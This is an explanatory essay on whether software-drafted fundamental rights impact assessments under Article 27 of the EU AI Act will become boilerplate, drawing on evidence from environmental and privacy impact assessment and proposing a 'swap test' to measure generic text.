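# Will automated AI impact assessments become boilerplate? Evidence from environmental, privacy and human rights assessment

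## What is an impact assessment, and when is it boilerplate?

An impact assessment is a documented study of the likely effects of a proposed action, done before the decision to go ahead so that decision-makers know what harm the action may do and what they could do about it. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) created the first legal duty to carry one out, and environmental impact assessment (EIA) has since spread to most countries. Lawmakers and companies then borrowed the method for other harms. A privacy impact assessment (PIA) examines how a system affects people's privacy. EU data protection law requires one form of it, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), where the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) examines how a company, project or policy affects internationally recognised human rights.

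Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that helps decide who receives welfare payments. The article also requires the AI Office, the European Commission's arm for supervising AI, to supply a questionnaire, "including through an automated tool". Critics of older kinds of impact assessment have long complained that many are boilerplate, with text that would read much the same for any other project. Software that fills in forms and writes fluent paragraphs could make this worse, or it could free assessors to focus on what is specific to each case. To tell which is happening, we need to know what an assessment should contain and how to recognise boilerplate.

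### The common procedure

Environmental, privacy and rights assessments follow roughly the same steps under different names. For example, a city might want to buy an AI system that scores housing benefit claims and sends the doubtful ones to a caseworker. Screening determines whether the plan needs an assessment. Scoping sets which rights, claimants and period the study will cover. In the prediction stage, assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, such as the chance that the system flags honest claimants with irregular wages, and the weeks of rent they would miss. The assessors compare alternatives, such as a simpler rule, more caseworkers or no new system. They also consult claimants, tenants' groups and outside experts, who may know of harms that the technical specifications omit. In the mitigation stage, they look for ways to avoid the harms, reduce them or compensate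 for them. The plan is then approved, amended or rejected. Follow-up after launch establishes whether the predictions came true and whether the promised safeguards exist.

Few assessments follow these steps in order, because a good consultation tends to reopen the scoping. Guides to the FRIA divide the procedure differently. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero for EU-funded researchers, has no official force. It groups planning, scoping and risk identification together, followed by risk analysis and management, and treats participation separately. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the procedure into five phases and is mainly for public authorities.

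Most laws on impact assessment require a study but don't dictate the outcome. Under NEPA, an agency may still build a dam after properly examining the damage it will do. EU data protection law goes a little further by requiring an organisation to consult the data protection authority before it proceeds if its DPIA shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. The usual theory is that decision-makers will often choose better if they have to look at the harm and know that others can see it too. This theory is weakest when an organisation has already made up its mind, and the organisation can still meet its legal duty in full by producing a document.

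### What Article 27 requires

The duty falls on deployers, the Act's word for those who use an AI system under their own authority. Providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, have separate duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 27*, the duty covers two groups of deployers. The first group is public bodies and private entities that provide public services. They must assess every use on Annex III, the Act's main list of high-risk uses, except critical infrastructure. The list includes biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services. The second group is deployers, public or private, that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk for certain kinds of insurance. A private company that provides no public services but filters job applications with AI is therefore using a high-risk system, yet does not have to carry out a FRIA.

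The assessment has six elements:

- (a) a description of the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
- (b) the period over which, and the frequency with which, the deployer intends to use it;
- (c) the categories of people and groups whom its use is likely to affect in the specific context;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people and groups, taking into account the information that the provider has to supply;
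- (e) a description of how the deployer will put human oversight into practice, according to the provider's instructions for use;
- (f) the measures the deployer will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

This list requires less than the common procedure does. It includes scoping and prediction, in (c) and (d), but not alternatives, so the city in the example need not ask whether more caseworkers would do the job better. None of the six elements requires the deployer to consult anyone. On a strict reading, the mitigation in (f) covers only what the deployer will do once a harm has occurred, so human oversight is the only preventive measure on the list. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a civil society paper that calls for active participation in FRIAs, rightly criticises the article's limited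 scope and its "minimal procedural safeguards".

Article 27 also sets no level of risk at which the deployer must give up the system. But under the monitoring rules in Article 26, a deployer must suspend a system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used according to the instructions. That duty depends on what the deployer notices while the system is running.

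The duty applies to the first use of a system. In "similar cases", which the article does not define, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. The deployer must update the information if it later considers that any of the six elements has changed or gone out of date, but the article sets no fixed interval for review.

After completing the assessment, the deployer reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, and submits the filled-out template. The Act exempts exceptional cases in which an authority has let a system into use before the normal checks.

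Many deployers will already have written a DPIA for the same system. The original Article 27 provided that where a DPIA already met one of its obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" it. In July 2026 the EU replaced that sentence. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the deployer may now insert cross-references to the relevant sections of the DPIA or include the relevant parts of it in the FRIA. The FRIA template must allow for both. The six elements of the FRIA did not change. The amendment sensibly saves deployers from answering the same question twice, but it also makes reusing existing text an ordinary way to complete a FRIA. That text will increasingly come from a standard form too, and software can easily move text between two such forms. In April 2026 the European Data Protection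 Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published a draft DPIA template. *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (Liebermann, 2026) describes the template's pre-defined fields for each stage of the assessment.

### The timetable

No deployer has to do any of this yet. The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, the date CECU still gave in its September 2025 paper, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved it to 2 December 2027. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's guide that Microsoft promoted, Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026, the Council endorsed it on 29 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute the delay to late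 technical standards, late national governance and conformity assessment frameworks, and a heavier compliance burden than expected. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028, when the Act takes full effect according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). That date does not affect the FRIA, which covers only systems on the Annex III list.

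The exemption for systems already on the market may matter more than the delay. The Act applies to high-risk systems that entered the market or went into service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. CMS reads this to mean that once one unit has been lawfully sold before that date, further units of the same type and model can go into service later without the high-risk obligations, including the FRIA, as long as the design stays the same. On that reading, a bank could start using a credit-scoring product in 2029 without having to do an assessment, if the provider had sold the first copy in November 2027. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

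The AI Office published a draft of the template, with a draft explanatory notice, on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and its questions follow the order of the six elements. Anyone may comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers who wanted to try the draft on one of their own systems had to volunteer by 4 December 2026. Once the template is final, deployers who owe a FRIA must use it, and the Commission will then turn it into an automated tool on its online information platform for the Act. The Commission describes the planned tool modestly, saying it will let deployers "fill in the template easily".

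Others have already published guidance. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, set out the key elements of a model template within weeks of the Act's entry into force. The ECNL guide comes with a questionnaire to which the organisation AlgorithmWatch contributed.

### Three functions of an assessment

Whether a filled-in template is any good depends on what it is for. An assessment can make the assessor think, inform other people, and leave a record for which someone is later accountable. The same document may serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

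The deliberative function of an impact assessment is its effect on the people who write it. Having to write down who may be harmed, and how, may lead them to consider dangers, alternatives and objections they would otherwise have overlooked. Much of this thinking happens in meetings and discarded drafts, so a reader who has only the final document may see little trace of it and cannot be sure it happened.

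How well an assessment informs others depends on how detailed it is and who can read it. A regulator can use the sentence "caseworkers have four minutes for each flagged claim" but can do almost nothing with "appropriate human oversight is in place". Article 27 gives the market surveillance authority access to the assessment but does not require the deployer to publish it, so Article 27 alone would not let a housing-benefit claimant read it.

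If a deployment goes wrong, an investigator can use the impact assessment to establish what the deployer knew before launch, which safeguards it promised and who approved the plan. This is possible even if nobody read the assessment when it was filed, but the document needs a date, a fixed version and commitments specific enough to check whether the deployer kept them.

When software writes an impact assessment, the record might be fuller and more orderly than one written by a tired official, but the official might think less about the system than before. Automated assessments therefore have to be judged separately on each function, such as keeping a record or making officials think about the system.

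### A swap test for boilerplate

Boilerplate is assessment text that would read the same for a different system, place or affected group. A swap test turns this into a number. Take a finished assessment, replace the system and the affected group with others, change the names throughout, and count the sentences that still hold. The boilerplate share is

share = sentences that still hold ÷ all sentences.

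Suppose the city's assessment of its housing-benefit system has 40 sentences. A reader replaces that system with one a university uses to rank applicants, and replaces the claimants with school-leavers. Thirty-four sentences still apply, including "The system may produce less accurate results for some groups, and trained staff will review its outputs." Six no longer apply, including the statement that the system treats a second address as a sign of fraud, the observation that separated parents who share custody often have two addresses, and the figure of four minutes per flagged claim. The share that still applies is 34 ÷ 40, or 85%.

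The share of sentences that survive depends on which system the reader swaps in. If the reader had used another city's housing-benefit system, sentences about rent arrears and eviction would have survived too, and the share would have been higher. A reader comparing two assessments has to apply an equally distant swap to both and state what it was. Changing the names also matters, because a sentence like "The City of Northbridge is committed to fairness" includes the city's name but gives no information about it, and a drafter can add many such sentences in seconds.

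Some sentences should survive the test, because every FRIA can define a fundamental right in the same words and cite the same article of the same law. If 12 of the 34 surviving sentences are legal background and method, a stricter count excludes them from both the surviving sentences and the total, which lowers the share from 85% (34 of 40) to 79% (22 of 28). The correction is small here but could be much larger in a longer document with an extensive legal preamble. The test is fairest when applied to elements (c), (d) and (f), which cover the affected groups, the risks and the countermeasures.

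The test measures how specific a text is, and specific text can be wrong. If the university's model uses postcodes, the city's sentence "The model makes no use of postcodes" would fail the swap and count in the city's favour, even if the city's model used them too. A low share therefore doesn't show that an assessment is good, and someone still has to compare its sentences with the system.

### Whether anything changed

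Research on impact assessment distinguishes two kinds of success. Procedural effectiveness means that the organisation followed the rules by completing the assessment on time, including every required element and sending the notification. Substantive effectiveness means that the assessment changed a design, a safeguard or a decision. The swap test measures neither, because a generic document can meet every procedural requirement, and even specific prose doesn't show that anyone acted on it. Finding that out requires comparing the plan before the assessment with what the organisation did afterwards.

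The city's case could end in four ways:

| | Design, safeguard or decision changed | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific text** | Assessors find that the second-address signal hits separated parents. The city removes it before launch. | Assessors describe the same problem on a full page. The city has already signed the contract and launches the system as it stands. |
| **Generic text** | A standard question about complaints makes a manager realise that claimants cannot appeal. The city adds an appeal; the form records only that "complaint mechanisms exist". | Staff copy standard paragraphs, file the form and launch the system as planned. |

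When people praise or condemn impact assessment, they usually have the top left or bottom right cell in mind. The other two cells show why text alone is poor evidence. In the bottom left, the assessment served its deliberative function, but the record is nearly useless and an outside reader would dismiss the document as boilerplate. In the top right, the document informs its readers well and would be damning evidence in a later lawsuit, but the separated parents still lose their payments. Automation bears directly on the top right cell, because if software can supply specific details, they no longer show that a person has looked at the case.

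It is harder to establish that an assessment changed a plan than the table makes it look. The city might have dropped the second-address signal anyway, after its own caseworkers complained. Officials may also discard a plan before anyone writes an assessment, because they know it would look bad on the form, and comparing drafts won't reveal that. And a good plan may need no changes. One assessment without changes therefore proves little, but a hundred in a row, for systems of uneven quality, would be hard to explain unless the assessments had no influence.

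### When reuse is legitimate

Text can be reused without being boilerplate. If a provider sells the same benefits system to fifty cities, the description of how the model computes its score is the same for all of them, and writing it separately for each would only add errors. Article 27 allows this reuse by letting deployers rely on earlier assessments and on the provider's. The new rule on DPIAs rests on the same reasoning.

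Reusing material from an earlier assessment is legitimate when the fact is common to both cases and someone has checked that it is. The provider's account of the model can be reused if the version is the same. Error rates are more doubtful, because a model that the provider tested on one population may do worse on another. The affected groups, the time caseworkers have and the route for complaints are specific to each city, and a provider is in no position to know them. A deployer that relies on an earlier assessment should be able to show that it compared the version, purpose, population and staffing. Without that comparison, "similar" is only an assumption, and the swap test will rightly give a high share.

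### Four degrees of automation

"Automated assessment" can mean anything from a web form to a program that does the whole assessment. We distinguish four degrees of automation because they replace different parts of the human work.

At the lowest degree of automation, the software is a guided form. It puts the questions in order, explains the terms, perhaps computes a score, and leaves people to find the facts and write the answers. The Commission's planned tool seems to be of this kind, judging by its description. Another example is a free desktop program from APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, which rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reported in October). Paper forms can be just as elaborate. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of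 data protection officers, runs to 64 pages. A form can encourage stock answers, although a person still has to write them.

At the next degree of automation, a person supplies some facts about the deployment and a language model drafts the text. Plutat's *fundamental-rights-impact-assessment-eu-ai-act-art-27*, for example, is a downloadable set of instructions for structuring or drafting a FRIA. It covers whether the duty applies, affected groups, safeguards, residual risk and notification. The listing showed 51 downloads, which is evidence that such tools are available, but not of how well they write. At this degree, the assessor edits the text instead of writing it, and generic sentences take no effort to produce.

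With log-derived facts, software fills in the factual parts of an assessment from the system's own logs, such as how many claims the system scored, how often it failed and how often a caseworker overruled it. A log is an automatic record of a system's inputs, outputs, errors and human interventions. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Text based on these logs would usually do well on the swap test, because the counts are specific to one system in one place. This degree of automation does not require software to draft any text, since a program could enter the figures in a form and leave all interpretation to a person.

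At the most automated end, an AI agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps and uses other software along the way, carries out the whole assessment. It would collect the contract and the provider's documentation, query the logs, choose which groups and harms to examine, judge the severity of the harms, propose safeguards, write the text and prepare the notification. The main difference from a guided form, where a person decides that separated parents deserve a paragraph, is that the agent chooses the harms. An official who approves the result may never learn which groups the agent considered and left out. Article 27 places the legal duty on the deployer, whatever software the deployer uses.

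## Did environmental impact assessments change decisions?

Environmental impact assessments have seldom stopped a project, but they have often changed its design or the conditions of its approval. Most of the studies supporting this conclusion are small and European, and many rely on asking people whether an assessment they had worked with made a difference. The United States has the longest legal record. Its courts first forced government agencies to take the assessment seriously, and later made clear that an agency that had done so could still go ahead.

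### How a short clause became a duty

NEPA's central clause requires the responsible official to write "a detailed statement" before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. This environmental impact statement (EIS) must cover the impact, the harm the agency cannot avoid, the alternatives, the relation between short-term use of the environment and its long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently use up. The clause contains no penalty for an official who writes a poor statement or ignores a good one.

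In December 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, adopted rules under which its hearing boards ignored a plant's environmental impact statement unless someone at the hearing raised an environmental issue. Commission staff still wrote a statement for each plant and sent it to the board with the licence application. Opponents challenged the rules and won in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1971). The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the statement to "accompany" a proposal through review, and the court held that officials therefore had to consider the statement as well as pass it on. It also held that the Act had created "judicially enforceable duties". A court would probably not overturn a decision on its merits unless the balance the agency had struck was arbitrary or clearly gave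 the environment too little weight, but it had to overturn a decision reached without "individualized consideration" of the environmental factors.

That phrase comes close to a legal ban on boilerplate, because a statement that would fit any reactor on any river does not show individual consideration of this one. The judges also thought it unrealistic to rely on outsiders to catch what the staff had missed, because many projects have no opponents with the information, energy and money to fight a licence.

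In 1989, the U.S. Supreme Court clarified the limits of the duty in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*. The Forest Service had approved plans for a ski resort in Washington State, near the winter range of the state's largest migratory deer herd. Its EIS put the possible loss at 15% of the herd, while the state's game department feared more than 50%. An appeals court ruled that the Service had to work out measures to protect the deer before granting the permit. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that NEPA prohibits "uninformed" but not "unwise" decisions. An EIS must discuss in reasonable detail how to reduce the harm, but the agency need not adopt any of the measures. The Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the whole herd would be lost, provided that it had first examined the loss.

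The justices still expected the procedure to do some good, describing it as "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". That is a claim about how officials behave, which a court cannot easily check.

After *Robertson*, an agency could disregard the harm it had found, but a judge could still find a gap in its EIS. The Supreme Court made that less likely in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Its EIS ran to more than 3,600 pages, according to the opinion extracts in Rieders Travis' *ADMINISTRATIVE LAW-NEPA-DEFERENCE TO ADMINISTRATION*. An appeals court still threw out the approval because it found that the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining the line would bring. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse.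 The majority told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and contents of an EIS, and held that the board did not have to study separate projects it had no authority over.

Lawyers disagree about how much the *Seven County* ruling changes. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says the ruling may tighten older rules, under which agencies already won most cases, and notes that three of the eight justices reached the same result without special deference. The lawyer Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead even where a court finds an error. Both may be right. An agency that misses something major or acts in bad faith can still lose, but a judge who has to defer to the agency on how much detail an EIS needs has weaker grounds for rejecting a generic one.

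### What the outcome studies found

Planning researchers have tested the justices' expectation, mostly outside the United States. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) compiled the results of a dozen studies published between 1993 and 2002. In the oldest, Kobus and Lee (1993) reviewed 22 British assessments and collected 19 questionnaires. *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions* (Wood and Jones, 1997) examined 40 decisions through documents and interviews with planners, developers and consultants. Ten Heuvelhof and Nauta (1997) telephoned more than 600 people involved in 100 Dutch projects. *Environmental Assessment in a Changing World* (Sadler, 1996) reported on an international study led by the Canadian government's assessment agency and the profession's international association. The study included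 a survey with 324 replies.

| Study | Effect on the decision to approve | Effect on the design |
|---|---|---|
| Kobus and Lee, UK | "Very important" in 0% of cases, "important" in 55% | Minor changes in 47%, major changes in 11% |
| Wood and Jones, UK | "Substantial" or "considerable" influence in 35%, "some" or "moderate" in 26%, "marginal" in 29%, none in 5% | Changes in 68% |
| Ten Heuvelhof and Nauta, Netherlands | Influence on the opinions of those involved in 68% | Changes in 52% |
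| Sadler, international | "Very influential" according to 23%, "moderately" according to 46% | "Very influential" on redesign according to 14%, "moderately" according to 42% |

The results in the table are fairly consistent, given how much the studies' methods differ. Assessments had a moderate influence on approval, and the project's design changed in some way in roughly half to two-thirds of cases. But some of the percentages come from very small samples. Kobus and Lee had 19 questionnaires, so their 47% is nine projects and their 11% is two.

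Wood and Jones also asked planning officers whether the decision would have gone the other way without the assessment. Only one officer (3%) thought so. Another 47% said the assessment had made no difference to the decision. The remaining half thought the decision would have been the same, but that the assessment had given them useful information or helped them to set conditions. Yet more than a third of the officers had credited the assessment with substantial or considerable influence. The two answers are compatible, because an official can rely heavily on a document that supports what they would have decided anyway. The officers may also have overstated the influence, since where they claimed it was more than marginal, the summary reports on the application did not reflect it.

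The amount of influence researchers find depends on the evidence they use. In 1994 two Dutch ministries published a study of ten assessments. Researchers found that two had been effective when they looked only at the project documents, four when they also reconstructed how each case had unfolded, and six when they went by the views of the people involved. The documents may leave out real influence, or participants may like to think their work mattered. Ten cases are too few to tell, but they are a reason not to judge an assessment by its documents or an official's account alone.

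The same warning applies to the international survey. More than half of the replies came from members of the International Association for Impact Assessment, who make or study assessments for a living. In the foreword to Sadler's report, the head of the Canadian agency answered "a clear yes" to whether assessment had helped people reach better decisions. The respondents were less sure about specifics. Only 28% thought assessment always led to better-informed decisions, and only 3% thought it always avoided irreversible changes. A majority rated current practice as unsuccessful or only marginally successful at making verifiable predictions and at advising decision-makers on alternatives. These admissions deserve more weight than the praise because the respondents had little to gain from them.

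Officials' satisfaction is also a poor guide to quality. The planning officers in Kobus and Lee's study found about 70% of the assessment reports satisfactory, but fewer than a quarter passed when the researchers applied a standard review checklist. The officers asked developers for more information in about 70% of cases, apparently whether or not they had found the report satisfactory. In a later survey of 58 planning officers in England and Wales, 28% said assessment had a large influence in practice and 67% said it should have, which suggests that many wanted it to have more influence.

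The most useful evidence on project design comes from Denmark. Christensen, Elsborg and colleagues (2003) studied 36 full assessments and 101 screenings in *Udbyttet af VVM*, an evaluation for the environment ministry, and tried to establish whether and when each project changed. In about half of the full assessments, the developer changed the project before formally applying. Projects changed during the formal process in over 90% of the full assessments, but most of those changes were minor.

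In *Mission Impossible*, Kørnøv, Christensen and Nielsen identified 725 points of discussion in the same 36 cases, and more than 80% of them arose from the two public hearings in each case. Residents asked about landscape and wildlife as well as noise and smells. But for industrial projects, most of the effects that officials judged significant were traditional ones, such as smoke, smell and waste, and the measures they imposed largely resembled what ordinary environmental law would have required. The researchers suggest this was partly because of habit, a lack of methods for measuring softer effects, and doubts about what the authority could legally regulate. No assessment covered cumulative effects, the combined harm from several projects.

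These findings may not apply in other countries, because in Denmark the public authority writes the assessment, whereas in most systems the developer does. *Theorising EIA effectiveness* calls the Danish system unique for that reason. An authority that writes its own report can hardly ignore it the way the Atomic Energy Commission ignored its staff's.

Later work has looked for effects beyond the decision itself. Cashmore, Bond and Cobb (2007), in *The Contribution of Environmental Assessment to Sustainable Development*, interviewed 29 people involved in three English projects: the filling of old mines, an offshore wind farm and the clean-up of a former chemical weapons site. All three went ahead. But the bird surveys for the wind farm revealed that the regional population of the common scoter, a sea duck, was about 100 times larger than previously thought, and it was then classed as internationally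 important. Residents near the mines learned that they lived beside important bat colonies, which many regarded as a nuisance. The researchers deliberately picked well-funded assessments, so these cases show what a good assessment can add but are weak evidence about the typical one.

### Why refusals are rare and redesigns common

In a 1996 international survey of 14 jurisdictions, six reported rejecting none of the projects they assessed, and the other eight reported rejecting between 1% and 20%. Taken alone, these figures make assessment look like a formality.

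But an official who discovers a harm can usually address it without refusing the project. If a quarry would drain a stream, the planning authority can limit its depth or make the operator pump water back. The English authority that approved the filling of the mines attached 54 conditions. In Sadler's survey, 72% of respondents thought assessment was very or moderately influential in setting conditions, a slightly higher share than said the same about the decision itself.

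An assessment also usually reaches the authority after the developer has chosen a site and paid for a design. At that stage, it is much easier to move a turbine or plant a screen of trees than to move the whole project. Cashmore and colleagues conclude that assessments mostly lead to fine-tuning. They attribute much of this to the practice of giving officials a separate report at the end, which is one of several institutional explanations for weak assessments.

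In the United States, developers have a particular reason to reduce harm early, because doing so can spare them an EIS. An agency that is unsure whether a project needs an EIS first writes a shorter study, called an environmental assessment. If it concludes that the effects will not be significant, it issues a "finding of no significant impact" and writes no EIS. If the project would cause significant harm, the developer can offer changes that bring the harm below the threshold, and the agency can then issue a "mitigated" finding. Suppose a road would fill four hectares of wetland, which the agency regards as significant. If the developer moves the road so that it fills only a quarter of a hectare and agrees to restore some wetland nearby, the agency can approve it without an EIS. This saves the developer a great deal of time and preserves most of the wetland, but a researcher who counts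 changes in EISs would miss both effects because no EIS was written.

The arrangement rewards a developer for getting just under the threshold but not for going further. The benefit also depends on someone checking, years later, that the developer restored the wetland.

Changes that developers make before filing are hard to count in any country. By interviewing the people concerned, Wood and Jones found that 31% of projects had changed only before the developer published the assessment. But a company that drops a marina from its plans after one conversation with a consultant may leave no record that it ever considered one. Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence that an effective assessment system deters developers from proposing the worst projects at all, and note that this effect is hard to measure. The refusal rate is therefore a weak test of substantive effectiveness, since a low rate could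 mean either that the system deters bad projects or that officials approve everything.

### Predictions and promises after approval

An assessment can change a design on paper without changing what the developer builds. Tinker et al. (2005), who studied English planning decisions, write that the safeguards in an assessment are often just non-binding proposals. The developer has to follow them only if the authority turns them into conditions, and even then someone must monitor and enforce those conditions. Later changes to a project can also make the promised safeguards irrelevant. In a British study from 1997, half of the projects changed after the developer had published the assessment.

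Few researchers have checked whether the predictions in environmental impact assessments came true. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* covered 865 predictions from 28 British projects. The auditors visited sites, interviewed people and searched documents, but could check only 488 of the predictions, or 56%. They judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate, so they confirmed only 44% of all the predictions.

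An earlier American audit of 239 forecasts, from a cross-section of 29 EISs, found few wrong forecasts and even fewer unforeseen impacts. But only 30% of the forecasts were close to the outcome without qualification, and the auditors rated almost as many others accurate mainly because they were so vague. A forecast that "traffic may increase at certain times" will pass an audit after almost any outcome. It also fits almost any project, so the swap test would identify it as boilerplate. A forecast that a junction will carry 400 more lorries a day is specific to the project, and a traffic count could show it to be wrong.

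If authorities criticise assessors only for wrong predictions, their safest course is to avoid definite ones. Sadler's respondents admitted that the profession was poor at making verifiable predictions, and they may have learned from experience that vague ones were safer.

### Copied reports

Copying is sometimes easier to prove than vagueness. In 2020 the authorities in Shenzhen published an environmental report on a plan to dredge a shipping channel through Shenzhen Bay. Readers noticed that it closely resembled a report for another port, Zhanjiang, whose name still appeared in the text. The copying would have been harder to notice if the drafters had replaced the name throughout.

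In a more recent American case, officials approved a data centre in Nevada on the basis of an entire environmental review made for a solar plant. A stay suspended the approval in September 2026. Two projects on the same land may share facts about its soil and wildlife, but an assessor cannot take the effects of running a data centre from a review of a solar plant. A solar plant produces electricity, while a data centre consumes it around the clock, may need water for cooling and usually keeps diesel generators for emergencies.

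Two cases are too few to show how common copying is. Both were found because someone looked, and more careful copying would have been harder to detect. The Shenzhen report contained a clue that any reader could spot, but software that adapts every place name, as even simple tools can do, would have removed it without improving the analysis. A copied prediction about fish stocks, for example, is harder to catch, because a reader would have to know the bay or have the other report to hand.

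### The dispute over cost and delay

The most politically powerful criticism of assessment in the United States is that it takes too long. The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, calculated that the EISs agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. The Utah railway won approval in December 2021, but construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. The majority complained, in a passage quoted by the National Law Review, that "a 1970 legislative acorn" had grown into "a judicial oak" that hindered infrastructure construction. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a weapon against major projects. It adds that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a challenger in a NEPA case.

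The Danish assessments also took time, averaging 22 months. Industrial projects took about 13 months and infrastructure projects up to two and a half years. Those periods include both public hearings, where most of the points of discussion arose, so consultation accounts for part of the delay.

Defenders of NEPA reply that critics exaggerate the role of the courts. Columbia Law School cites John Ruple and Kayla Race, who studied 1,499 federal court cases and found that opponents challenged only about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court between 2001 and 2013, and that the number of suits was falling. It also cites David Adelman, who found in 2024 that most federal energy projects either go through a streamlined review or avoid federal regulation altogether. Ruple and other colleagues later studied more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions and traced much of the delay to tight budgets, staff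 turnover, applicants who were slow to supply information, and the requirements of other laws.

The reply is strong against the claim that lawsuits delay federal projects in general. It is weaker for large, contested projects, because an average over all decisions includes many that nobody would challenge. It also leaves out the effect of the threat of a lawsuit. An agency that fears a judge will find a gap has reason to write thousands of pages, and the 3,600 pages on the Utah railway look like a product of that fear. This length does little to help the people deciding, who have to find the few pages that matter among the many written for a judge.

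The two sides also judge assessments by different standards. Hochstetler (2017), in *Environmental impact assessment*, found this in Brazil, which has some of the strongest assessment procedures in Latin America. Businesses and their allies in government called the system ineffective because it was slow and expensive, while environmental and community activists said it failed to protect what they cared about. Neither group gave much credit to the officials who had improved the procedure. Neither a faster process nor one that stopped more projects would satisfy both groups.

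### The American rollback

In the United States, critics who blame assessments for delay have largely won. In 2023 Congress limited most EISs to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, not counting appendices, and gave agencies two years to complete them. The Trump administration went much further. In April 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the rules it had issued in 1978 on how all federal agencies should carry out NEPA. The withdrawal became final in January 2026 and leaves each agency to follow its own procedures, though NEPA itself still requires the detailed statement.

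In April 2025 the Department of the Interior adopted emergency procedures for certain energy projects that allow about 28 days for an environmental impact statement (EIS) and 14 days for the shorter environmental assessment. A budget law of July 2025 lets developers who pay 125% of the expected cost of a review get an EIS within a year or an environmental assessment within six months.

A page limit may improve the documents by forcing an agency to leave out general material and concentrate on the effects that matter, which is what readers of a 3,600-page EIS would want. But with a 28-day deadline, a biologist cannot survey migrating birds that pass through at another time of year, and residents have little chance to study a draft and respond to it. Staff who have to finish in a month will have to rely mostly on existing data and on text from earlier reviews, or on software that drafts the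 text. Courts once insisted on individual consideration but now have instructions to defer to the agency on how much detail is enough.

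## Did privacy impact assessments change decisions?

Privacy impact assessments have changed some systems, but the clearest changes came after an outsider had read the assessment or challenged the plan. Few outsiders get that chance, because most organisations write and approve their own privacy assessments and keep them in their files. Environmental assessments, by contrast, usually go to a planning authority or a public hearing before approval. Keeping privacy assessments in-house also makes their effects hard to study. The best evidence comes from a comparison of two American agencies, an audit by a European regulator, a small survey of practitioners and two British disputes.

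### Two legal duties

Section 208 of the US E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to carry out a PIA before they develop or buy information technology that handles identifiable personal information. Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, describe the procedure as roughly modelled on NEPA. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires an agency to identify the threats to privacy, discuss alternatives and safeguards, give reasons for the final design, and list the choices it made "as a result of performing the PIA". The last requirement is unusual because the agency must report directly whether the assessment changed anything.

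An agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the PIA, and the agency publishes it online if practicable. But the Act does not provide for public consultation. In 2006 a federal court let an agency withhold draft PIAs for an airline passenger-screening system from a privacy group because the drafts preceded the agency's decision. OMB also encouraged agencies to settle their budgets before releasing PIAs, when outsiders could no longer influence the spending. By 2008 nobody had challenged a PIA in court, whereas opponents of nuclear plants had won the *Calvert Cliffs* case within two years of NEPA taking effect.

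In Europe, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required DPIAs since 2018. A DPIA must contain:

- a systematic description of what the organisation will do with the data and why;
- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate to the purpose;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures planned to address those risks.

The second element goes further than anything in the AI Act's FRIA, because an organisation can hardly show that it needs the data without considering other ways of reaching the same goal. Under Article 35, organisations must also seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", but they do not have to publish the result of the assessment.

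In practice, Article 36 requires an organisation to consult the regulator when the risk remains high after the planned safeguards. The organisation grades that risk itself, so the duty to consult can depend on whether someone writes "high" or "medium" in one box of a table. The UK kept both articles after it left the EU.

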